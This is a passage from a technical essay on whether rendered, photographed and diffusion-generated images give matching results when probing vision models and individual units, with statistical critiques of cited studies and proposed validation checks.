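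In 85% of the pairs, ResNet-18 was right on both images or wrong on both. To find the chance level, assume that success on the photographs has nothing to do with success on the renders, and that the model is right on a share p of the photographs. The five correct renders then agree with their photographs with probability p, and the five wrong ones with probability 1 − p:

$$0.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5$$

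Chance agreement is therefore 50% whatever the value of p. Corrected for chance, 85% agreement is a κ of 0.7.

Agreement was lower for metallic objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. Metal reflects its surroundings, so its appearance depends on the whole room, and it scans badly. But with ten photographs per object, an agreement rate of 85% has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance may explain part of the difference. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that better materials might raise agreement, but say confirming this would take a more comprehensive study.

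The 85% agreement is probably higher than ordinary renders would achieve, since few researchers model a room this carefully. Correctness is also a coarse measure. If ResNet-18 labels the rendered mug a bucket and the real one a pill bottle, the pair counts as agreement because both labels are wrong.

Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, rebuilt 53 rendered car interiors in a real car, with three people as drivers and a doll as the baby. They asked an industrial vision-language system about features such as the seat belt, a phone or a suitcase. For 89% of the features, the system was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both.

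This is weaker evidence than 3DB's 85%, because Sorokin and Friedl didn't balance right and wrong answers or report the agreement expected by chance. If the system was correct on 90% of the features in each kind of image, chance agreement would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and κ would be only 0.39.

Agreement also depended on the feature. Results for the two images differed in only 2% of cases for features such as the driver's emotion and gender. The system had more trouble with luggage partly hidden by the front seats and with seat belts worn over a black shirt. When Sorokin and Friedl processed the renders to imitate the colours and blur of the real pictures, agreement rose by only 2.6%. They suggest this may be because objects that are hard to make out in reality became hard to make out in the altered renders too.

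### A weakness planted with photographs

Ruiz and colleagues checked whether simulated faces could reveal a weakness whose cause they knew before searching for faces that networks fail to match. They trained one network on about 491,000 face photographs. They trained a second without the photographs of faces turned far to one side (yaw below −0.5), which left about 440,000, and a third without those turned far to the other side (yaw above 0.5), which left about 449,000.

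They then rendered 25 synthetic people, each once from the front and again at yaws from −1 to 1, where −1 and 1 are full profiles. For each network, they plotted the similarity between the embeddings of the frontal and turned views. The areas between the normal network's curve and those of the other two were:

| Photographs removed | Yaw −1 to −0.5 | Yaw −0.5 to 0.5 | Yaw 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
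| Yaw below −0.5 | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Yaw above 0.5 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so an area of 8.69 over such a short interval must be a sum over many sampled angles. Only comparisons between the areas are meaningful, but the middle interval is twice as wide as the others.

Each network did worst on the side that was missing from its training photographs. This is good evidence that the renders reveal real weaknesses in the networks, because the experimenters knew in advance where each weakness should appear, and a general difficulty with renders would have affected both sides equally.

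However, the network trained without negative yaws lost similarity on both sides at full profile, 0.18 on its weak side and 0.10 on the other. The network trained without positive yaws lost 0.16 on its weak side and 0.01 on the other. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the general losses to the smaller training sets, but both networks had fewer photographs, and only one lost much on its intact side. Chance differences between training runs could be responsible, and training several networks of each kind would show whether they are.

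The experiment also tests only one direction of inference. It shows that a weakness caused by missing photographs appears on renders. A weakness first found on renders, such as the trouble with long noses and tucked jaws found in the later search, might not appear on photographs.

### A bound on average error

Ruiz and colleagues relate their approach to a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 about models that learn from one kind of data and work on another. Let p be the distribution of photographs, q the distribution of renders, and h a model that answers yes or no. Then

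$$\epsilon_p(h)\le\epsilon_q(h)+d_1(q,p)+\min\big\{\mathbb E_p|g_q-g_p|,\ \mathbb E_q|g_q-g_p|\big\}$$

Here $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_q$ are the model's error rates on photographs and renders, and $g_p$ and $g_q$ are the correct answers in each domain. The last term should be close to zero, since the correct answer for a picture of a dog is "dog" in both domains. The middle term, $d_1$, measures how different the two distributions are. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of images, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

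For renders and photographs, the theorem's bound will often be uninformative. If some program can tell them apart with accuracy a on an even mix, then $d_1$ is at least 2(2a − 1). At 75% accuracy, $d_1$ is at least 1, so the upper bound on the error rate for photographs is at least 100%.

A tight bound wouldn't be enough either, because it concerns averages. A model could be wrong on 5% of renders and 5% of photographs and fail on completely different scenes in each. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that they care about individual examples, and that the theorem covers only yes-or-no classification. They therefore state a separate condition, that a render and a photograph with corresponding parameters usually give similar losses:

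$$P\big(|L_{\text{render}}-L_{\text{photo}}|<\varepsilon\big)>\theta$$

For a unit, the response takes the place of the loss L. No theorem ensures that the condition holds, but we can estimate θ from matched pairs. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, 3DB's result gives a θ of about 0.85 for its selected scenes. A whole tuning curve is harder to reproduce. If each of 13 points had an 85% chance of matching, independently of the others, all 13 would match only 12% of the time. The mismatches probably aren't independent, though, because a bad material affects every view.

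### Bad assets that look like insensitivity

Leclerc and colleagues also rendered objects from 16 ImageNet classes in easy poses on a white background. On average, ResNet-18 recognised 70% of these renders, compared with 63% of ImageNet's photographs of the same classes, so it had no general difficulty with renders. Individual objects were another matter:

| Object | Correct on renders (%) | Correct on photographs (%) |
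|---|---|---|
| Pitcher | 7.9 | 52 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84 |
| Teapot | 47.8 | 80 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76 |
| Spatula | 76.1 | 18 |

Across all 16 objects, accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renders have a correlation of only about 0.17. A close match would be surprising, because the photographs of a mug, for example, show many different mugs in many kitchens, while the renders all show a single 3D model. But in a sweep with that pitcher, accuracy is already so low that it can barely fall, so the vision model will seem unaffected by whatever makes recognition harder.

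The low accuracies for the mug and the bowl may come from the objects themselves being poor examples of their classes, rather than from the look of the renders. In the studio room, these were among the objects whose photographs agreed best with their renders. If Leclerc and colleagues used the same mug and bowl in both experiments, which seems likely, ResNet-18 also tended to misclassify the real objects when it misclassified the rendered ones.

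When rendered and real scenes differ in content, the effect of that difference can also be mistaken for a domain gap. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that multimodal models generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, and suggests that the synthetic scenes may differ from the models' training data. But the synthetic scenes also contained oddities such as green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck the size of a remote control, which might be just as confusing in a photograph.

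### Comparisons inside the model

A model can give the same answer to a render and a photograph for different reasons. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 2,126 frames from the KITTI driving videos and their counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives with computer graphics. They altered each image as little as possible to push a driving model's output towards a different value, then added up the alterations by type of object to estimate how much the output depended on the road, the buildings or the sky.

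For a network that marks the drivable area and lane lines, buildings mattered less in the renders than in the photographs for both tasks. Its outputs weren't very similar either. The drivable areas it marked in a photograph and the matching render had an average IoU of about 0.45, although imperfect alignment between the two images could account for some of the mismatch. The results for a second network, which predicts a steering angle, deserve less weight because the median alteration in a sample of 50 renders missed its target by 0.40, five times the tolerance that Safaei and colleagues had set.

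A follow-up, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), found almost no correlation between how well the outputs agreed and how well the evidence behind them agreed. On held-out scenes, the rank correlations were between −0.07 and −0.02. However, the synthetic images came from diffusion models trained to imitate Virtual KITTI, not directly from a renderer. Two ways of computing the evidence also ranked the image generators inconsistently for two of the three outputs tested, and noisy measurements tend to push a correlation towards zero.

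There is less evidence about single units than about whole layers. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) presents a tool that lets users manipulate a 3D dog and watch how units in InceptionV1 respond. It justifies using renders by citing Aubry and Russell, who compared how whole layers respond to renders and photographs.

Aubry and Russell repeated their split of the variance on ETH-80, a set of photographs of 80 objects from 41 viewpoints each, and found the same trends as with renders, but smaller changes. Between AlexNet's last pooling layer and its second fully connected layer, the share due to rotation fell from 35% to 30%, and the share due to differences between objects rose from 22% to 31%. With renders, the share due to viewpoint, which there included position and size, fell from 26% to 16%, and the share due to the object rose from 28% to 49%. The changes might be smaller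 because ETH-80 has different objects and far fewer of them.

They also matched each photograph of a chair to the render with the most similar activations in the pooling layer. For 60% of photographs, the render's orientation was within 20° of the chair's true orientation, compared with 11% expected by chance. The layer as a whole therefore encodes orientation similarly in both kinds of image.

The analysis pools the variance of all the units in a layer, so it doesn't show what happens in a given unit. If one unit were tuned to viewpoint only in renders, and another were tuned to it equally strongly but only in photographs, the layer's shares would be the same for both kinds of image.

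In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) compare single units' responses to photographs and synthetic images, but the synthetic images come from diffusion models. They labelled units in a scene classifier with concepts such as "skyscraper" or "cars", then made synthetic versions of photographs that contained these things. The relevant unit responded more strongly to the photograph in 74% of pairs when the diffusion model started from the photograph and kept its layout, and in 66% when it used only a text prompt.

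When they instead picked units that were close to their maximum on the photograph, the figures rose to 92% and 96%. That comparison is biased, because a unit chosen for a very high response to one image will usually respond less to any other, even another photograph. The 74% figure doesn't have this bias, and it suggests that the source of an image can affect a unit's response even when the content is similar. However, the synthetic version may also have lost or distorted the object that the unit detects.

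Extending 3DB's experiment to units would be easy. The matched renders and photographs already exist, so someone with access to them would only have to run them through ResNet-18 again and record the activations.

### Which details of rendering matter

Some flaws in a render may be harmless. In *Computer Graphics from a Neuroscientist's Perspective*, Kapoor and Egger (2025) studied several rendering details, though for a different purpose. They rendered five views of each of about 37,000 meshes, then made altered versions of this dataset, for example without shadows, without shading, without shiny highlights, with random textures, or with restricted camera viewpoints. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 on each version and measured how closely the networks' activations matched recordings from visual cortex.

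Changes in rotation and texture had significant effects on how well the networks matched the brain data. In Kapoor and Egger's comparison, networks trained on the unaltered renders almost always matched the data better than untrained networks, but not as well as networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The photographs may have had an advantage because they are more realistic, or because ImageNet is larger and more varied.

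These results are about training images, so they don't show which details of a render affect a trained network's responses. To find out, an experimenter can vary each rendering setting while keeping the dog in place. If removing all shadows leaves the "dog head" unit's curve unchanged, slightly wrong shadows are unlikely to matter. If changing the shininess of the fur moves the curve's peak, the experimenter needs a better fur material before drawing conclusions about pose.

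One setting to include is tone mapping, which Kapoor and Egger didn't vary. A renderer computes light over a very wide range, and tone mapping converts it into the limited range of pixel values in an ordinary image. Cameras do something similar. With a common conversion curve, a surface that reflects 20% of the maximum light gets a pixel value of 123 out of 255. Without the curve, it gets 51, and the whole scene looks much darker. Sorokin and Friedl adjusted their renderer to copy the automatic exposure of the camera in their car, and noted that a different camera might need a different adjustment.

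### Checks for a study of a single unit

A researcher who wants to apply a rendered tuning curve to photographs can run four checks:

1. Compare the baseline with photographs. Record the unit's responses to a few hundred photographs of the same kind of object, and check that the response to the baseline render falls within their range. A much lower response suggests a bad asset or an unsuitable scene. A much higher one, like the responses to drawn curves in InceptionV1, means that the sweep covers activations that photographs rarely produce.

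2. Use several assets, and report how many were rejected. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) describes buying about 100 3D models and keeping the 30 best that looked real to people and that a classifier recognised. This prevents sweeps that start from a failed baseline, but it also favours objects that suit the classifier. For a unit, it is safer to select assets using one set of views and measure the curve on another.

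3. Photograph a few points of the sweep. For the "dog head" unit, front and profile views on grass and indoors would be enough to reveal a large interaction between the source of the image and the view. A toy dog and a scan of it would do, if the unit responds to the toy. *Strike (with) a Pose* offers a cheaper method that starts from existing photographs, about three per object. Its researchers erased the object from each photograph, filled the gap with matching background, and inserted a render of the object in the same pose. Only the object then differs between the two images. The shape of the two curves matters more than their height, and matched pairs should agree better than randomly paired images do.

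4. Repeat the sweep in a second renderer, for example a ray tracer if the first was a game engine. If the preferred angle moves, the curve depends on how the software draws the dog. If it stays put, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because both programs use the same mesh and texture and will reproduce any flaws in them.

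## Rendered images compared with diffusion-generated images

Diffusion models can produce images of dogs that look more like photographs than most renders do, and the researcher only has to type a description instead of obtaining a 3D model of a dog. But the researcher knows less about the resulting image. A rendered dog's head is at 60° because the scene file sets that angle, whereas a diffusion model prompted for 60° may produce a different angle, so someone has to check the image.

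### The best case for each source

*PUG* uses a game engine partly because a generator may ignore part of a prompt, while the engine applies every setting in the scene file. Tuning curves depend on images that match their labels. If a quarter of the images labelled "profile" actually show the dog at 45°, the point at 90° on the curve averages the responses at two angles. Renders also make it easy to change one thing at a time, whereas changing "lit from the left" to "lit from the right" in a prompt may also produce a different dog.

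Diffusion models can draw almost anything that has a name. A user can prompt for any of ImageNet's dog breeds, but Galella and colleagues found no suitable 3D model for most of them. The generator has also learned from photographs what wet fur looks like and where dogs tend to lie, which an artist would have to model in a 3D scene.

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an early test set of diffusion-generated images, paired each of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for a total of 61,811 combinations. It turned each combination into a prompt for Stable Diffusion 2.1, such as "a backpack in the wheat field". PUG, which uses rendered scenes, has 64 backgrounds.

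### Why ImageNet-D looked so hard

The generated images were initially easy for CLIP, which recognised the object in 94–96% of them, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. This may be because generated objects are more typical than photographed ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also interprets prompts with a text encoder trained by the same method as CLIP, which could make its images easier for CLIP to recognise. Generated images therefore have their own domain gap, even when they look realistic.

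Zhang and colleagues wanted a difficult test, so they kept only images that four models all misclassified. This filter also keeps the generator's mistakes. If a prompt for a ladle produces a bowl, a classifier that correctly answers "bowl" is counted as wrong. Graduate students therefore checked the images, and then 679 crowd workers did. The workers could accept an image if they recognised the named object in it or if the object shown could serve the same purpose. The check did not cover whether the background, texture or material matched the prompt.

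On the remaining 4,835 images, accuracy was up to 60 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Most of that drop probably comes from how the images were selected rather than from their unusual backgrounds and materials. Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and those were even harder. A version of CLIP not used in the filtering scored 11% on the filtered photographs and 22% on ImageNet-D.

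ImageNet-D can supply examples of failures, but it can't show how much a background matters, because the object also changes from image to image. The backpack in a wheat field is not the same one as in a swimming pool.

### Testing descriptions of monkey neurons

Generated images are better suited to testing whether a description of a unit is roughly right. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, did this for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They worked with "digital twins", networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. For each neuron, they took these steps:

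1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and pick the 15 with the highest predicted responses.
2. Have a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, describe each of the 15 in a detailed paragraph, then summarise what the descriptions have in common. One V4 neuron's summary described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.
3. Turn the summary into several prompts and have Imagen 4.0, a text-to-image model, draw them.
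4. Rotate, resize and shift each picture to find the version that excites the twin most.
5. Check whether the best picture beats 95% of the photographs.

It did for 96.1% of neurons in both areas. Random photographs that went through the same rotating and shifting did so for only 8–9%.

That baseline looks too low for a fair comparison. One random photograph in 20 beats 95% of photographs by definition, so the better of two would do so 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% of the time, even without step 4. Judging by the published figure, Lad and colleagues seem to have compared the best of several generated pictures with one or two random photographs, or with a typical one. The best of ten random photographs would beat 95% of photographs for 40% of neurons, but would beat 99% for only about 10% of neurons. The generated pictures beat 99% of photographs for 84% of V4 neurons and 81% of V1 neurons, so the descriptions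 clearly contain information about the neurons, even if the reported margin is too large.

Passing the test still doesn't show which parts of a description matter. Suppose the prompt describes a dark, glossy sphere with a bright highlight, surrounded by skin. Even if the neuron responds strongly to the picture, it might respond just as strongly without the highlight. Checking this requires removing the highlight without changing the sphere, which a renderer can do with one setting.

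Lad and colleagues added step 4 because the descriptions captured the content that excited a neuron better than the position, size or angle at which it should appear. A renderer or a simple drawing program sets these properties exactly. Descriptions also worked less well for the images that suppressed neurons in V1, where pictures based on them brought 57% of the neurons tested below the 5th percentile, compared with 98% in V4. V1 neurons depend heavily on orientation and stripe spacing, which are hard to convey in a sentence.

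Lad and colleagues never showed the generated pictures to a monkey. They also point out that Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twins all learned from images much like ImageNet's, so the models might agree for reasons unrelated to the neurons. The first limitation does not apply to a unit in a vision model, because the researcher can run the pictures through the network itself.

### How closely generators follow an angle

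Taioli, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *DiTailed*, asked image-editing models to take a product out of a photograph of a furnished room and show it on a white background, turned to an exact angle. They rendered the correct answer from a 3D model of the same product, and used a program that estimates orientation to compare the two. These are the average errors in degrees. The last two columns of angles are small, so I have added, as the final row, the error of a model that always draws the front view:

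| Model | Left view (about 32°) | Front view (0°) | Right view (about 15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 5.0 | 47.2 | 21.0 | 37.2 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 21.7 | 23.7 | 38.9 |
| FLUX.2 | 48.2 | 11.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 46.3 | 18.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 39.1 | 18.5 | 31.7 |
| Always the front view (calculated) | 32 | 0 | 15 |

Four of the five models did worse on left views than a model that ignored the angle, and all five did worse on right views. The true errors could be larger, because Taioli and colleagues discarded errors above 90° as probable failures of the measuring program.

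Some models turned the object the wrong way. A sofa that should face 32° to the left but faces 32° to the right is off by 64°. The word "left" may be part of the problem, because it can mean the viewer's left or the sofa's. Pictures with the wrong texture or shape were also common. In one example the pattern on a pillow changed, and in another the shape and texture of a sofa changed.

After further training on about 12,000 rendered examples, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 missed the requested angle by 1.0° to 2.4° on average. Always drawing the average left or right view from the training set would give errors of roughly 6° for left views and 4° for right views, so the model did learn to follow the requested angle. But the examples were household products, mostly seen from within 45° of the front, so they don't show that the model could draw a dog in profile. The model also reached this accuracy by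 training on renders.

Unreliable angles also leave gaps in an experiment. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) generated each object in four orientations from two camera heights for its benchmark, then kept only the combinations in which another model could confirm the direction the object faced. This is sensible for a benchmark, but in a full factorial design the missing combinations may be the ones that would have revealed an interaction.

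### How well generators handle light

In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image generators from the past four years on photographs of indoor scenes lit by a flash from different directions. They covered the real grey ball in each photograph with a flat grey disc, asked the generator to draw a matte ball there, and estimated the light's direction from the drawn ball's shading.

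The median error ranged from 11° for FLUX.1 Fill, released in 2024, to 35° for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. The measurement itself had a median error of 2.6° on rendered balls and at most about 9° on photographs, so the best generators may be more accurate than measured.

Generators also tended to draw balls as if the light came from closer to the front than it did. In a typical model, a ball that looked lit from 25° to the side came from a scene lit from about 45°. The median error was 42° for light from above and behind, compared with 12° for light from the front.

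This experiment tests whether a new object matches the light already in a photograph, not whether a generator follows a prompt such as "lit from 40° to the left". It is most relevant to researchers who insert objects into existing scenes. Looking at the images isn't a sufficient check, because Giroux and colleagues cite studies in which people often missed lighting errors smaller than 30° to 40°.

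### Guiding diffusion with a render

Hybrid methods take the geometry from a render and everything else from a diffusion model. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Images with 3D Annotations Using Diffusion Models*, introduced one called 3D-DST:

1. Choose a 3D model and a camera position, and render the object without a background.
2. Reduce the render to an edge map, a line drawing that marks sharp changes in brightness.
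3. Write a prompt with the object's name, and have a language model add details such as colours, weather and surroundings.
4. Give the prompt and the edge map to Stable Diffusion. An additional network called ControlNet uses the map to steer each denoising step.
5. Label the finished image with the pose from the render.

The researchers also tried depth maps, which record the distance to the surface at each pixel, but edge maps gave better-looking results. The method worked poorly for unusual viewpoints, such as a car seen from below, so they added a filter to remove failed images.

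3D-DST was built to make training data, and pretraining on its images raised one classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 84.3% to 88.1%. But training can tolerate some wrong labels, so this gain doesn't show that the pose is right in any particular image.

*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) applies the same idea to a newer generator, FLUX. It removes words about viewpoint from the prompts because the edge maps already contain that information. For labels, it reuses the boxes that mark each vehicle's position in the render, since these stay correct even if the generator draws the vehicle facing backwards.

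A related method restyles the render itself. In *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens*, Lu, Fowlkes and Berg (2026) rendered 800 objects from 20 viewpoints each and used Google's Nano Banana to turn the renders into realistic scenes without changing the pose. After removing images with the wrong pose, floating objects or other errors, they kept 6,559 of the 16,000, about eight per object. Nano Banana often failed when the camera pointed steeply down or tilted to one side.

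They used these images and a much larger set of plain renders to train a generator that accepts camera settings as numbers. A small network turns the numbers into an extra "word" in the prompt. To measure the results, they trained another network to estimate the camera's angle around the object. These are the differences between its estimates and the intended angles, in degrees:

| Images | Mean | Median |
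|---|---|---|
| Plain renders | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| Diffusion guided by rendered edges | 4.16 | 2.12 |
| Restyled renders, after filtering | 11.14 | 4.41 |
| Camera settings in the prompt | 18.11 | 7.63 |
| Diffusion guided by rendered depth | 25.65 | 5.25 |

The angles of the plain renders are exact, so the first row shows the error of the estimating network. That network had trained on the kinds of images in the first three rows, which gives those rows an advantage over the other two. Even so, the objects in the edge-guided images can't have faced the wrong way very often, or the mean error for those images would be much higher.

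Depth guidance has a low median error but a high mean, so most images were close and some were far off. With a typical error of 6°, the mean would be this high if about one image in nine faced exactly backwards. One possible reason is that the front and back of a car have similar depth maps, whereas an edge map can also show the headlights.

Small errors in angle barely widen a tuning curve, but reversed images can add a false response. Errors with a median of about 5° would widen a bell curve with σ = 29° to only about 30°. If a unit responds with 9 to the front of a dog and 0 to the back, and one image in nine is reversed, its average response would be 8 to images meant to show the front and 1 to images meant to show the back. The researcher might then conclude that the unit responds weakly to the backs of dogs.

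### What drifts when the shape stays fixed

An edge map fixes the outline and some inner lines, but the coat, lighting and background can change between images. If these changes are unrelated to the angle, they act as noise, which the researcher can reduce by generating many images at each angle and averaging the responses. If the responses at one angle have a standard deviation of 3, averaging over 36 images reduces the standard error to 0.5.

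Averaging doesn't help if the changes depend on the angle. A generator that learned from photographs might put dogs facing the camera on sofas and dogs in profile in fields, because people photograph them that way. A unit that responds to sofas would then appear to respond to dogs facing the camera. The same problem arises with the "dog head" unit's top photographs, and it can occur even when every pose label is correct. Specifying the same background in every prompt reduces the risk if the generator follows the prompt.

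The three approaches compare as follows:

| Property | Renders | Diffusion from text | Diffusion guided by a render |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness of factor values | Exact for every scene parameter | Often poor for angles | Often within a few degrees for pose, but no direct control of light |
| Does the rest stay fixed? | Yes, apart from effects such as shadows | Usually not | Mainly the shape |
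| Known ground truth | Complete, including depth and outlines | Only the prompt, which needs checking | Intended pose and position, which need checking |
| Realism | Depends on the assets and renderer | Often high | Often high, but worse at unusual angles |
| Range of concepts | Objects with a 3D model | Almost anything with a name | Available 3D shapes with any coat or setting |
| Main cost | Finding and preparing assets | Checking images | Both |
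| Repeatability | Can add new values to the same scene later | Needs the same model, settings and random seed | Reuses the geometry but has the same limits as text |

For renders, "exact" still depends on how well someone has aligned the meshes.

Rendering and diffusion require work at different stages. Once the assets are ready, PUG renders an image in about one second. A diffusion model can generate images of a new concept immediately, but people may then have to inspect thousands of them, as they did for ImageNet-D. To make a generator follow camera settings, Lu and colleagues first had to prepare 3,111 3D models, then train it for about 28 hours on one A100 GPU.

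A researcher can normally recreate an image from an open diffusion model by saving the random seed and settings. But adding a 45° view of a dog between existing views at 30° and 60° means generating a new image, which may show a different dog. The owner of a commercial generator may also change or withdraw it, so researchers should save the images as well as the prompts.

### Testing "dog head in profile, any light"

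Suppose a unit seems to respond to dog heads in profile in any light. This would mean that it prefers dogs to other animals, prefers profiles to other views, and responds about equally in different kinds of light.

Generated images are a good place to start. The researcher could request profiles of 50 dog breeds in midday sun, candlelight and fog, along with dogs facing the camera and profiles of cats, wolves and horses. If wolves and horses excite the unit as much as dogs do, "long snout in profile" is a better description of what it responds to. If the response stays strong across all 50 breeds, their coats and backgrounds probably matter little, even though the researcher didn't control them.

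A drop in response is harder to interpret with diffusion-generated images. The unit may respond less to candlelit dogs because the picture is darker, or because the generator turned the dog's head towards the candle. If the generator lights most dogs from near the front whatever the prompt requests, a steady response doesn't show that the unit responds to dogs regardless of lighting.

Renders can measure both factors. With ten dog models, 13 head angles and 24 light directions, a full factorial design takes 3,120 images, or 52 minutes on one GPU at PUG's speed. The curve might peak at 70°, in which case "profile" was only roughly right. Or the response to a profile might be 9 with light from the front and 2 with light from behind, when the head is mostly a dark silhouette. The unit would then be selective for profiles but not invariant to light. (These numbers are invented.)

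If the unit responds to generated dogs but to none of the ten rendered ones, the renders may lack something that activates it, such as realistic fur. The researcher can test this with hybrid images, made by extracting edge maps from the same renders and using a diffusion model to fill in the coat. If the unit responds to the hybrids, the shape was adequate and the renders lacked something in the surface, light or background. Rendering the original meshes with better fur would then show whether changing the surface alone is enough.

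Photographs come last because they take the longest to control. Photographing ten real dogs from the front and in profile, with a lamp first in front of each dog and then behind it, gives 40 pictures. These are too few for a tuning curve, but they can show whether the large differences found with renders also occur in photographs. If the unit still responds strongly to photographed backlit profiles, the researcher should compare the rendered and real silhouettes before calling it sensitive to light.
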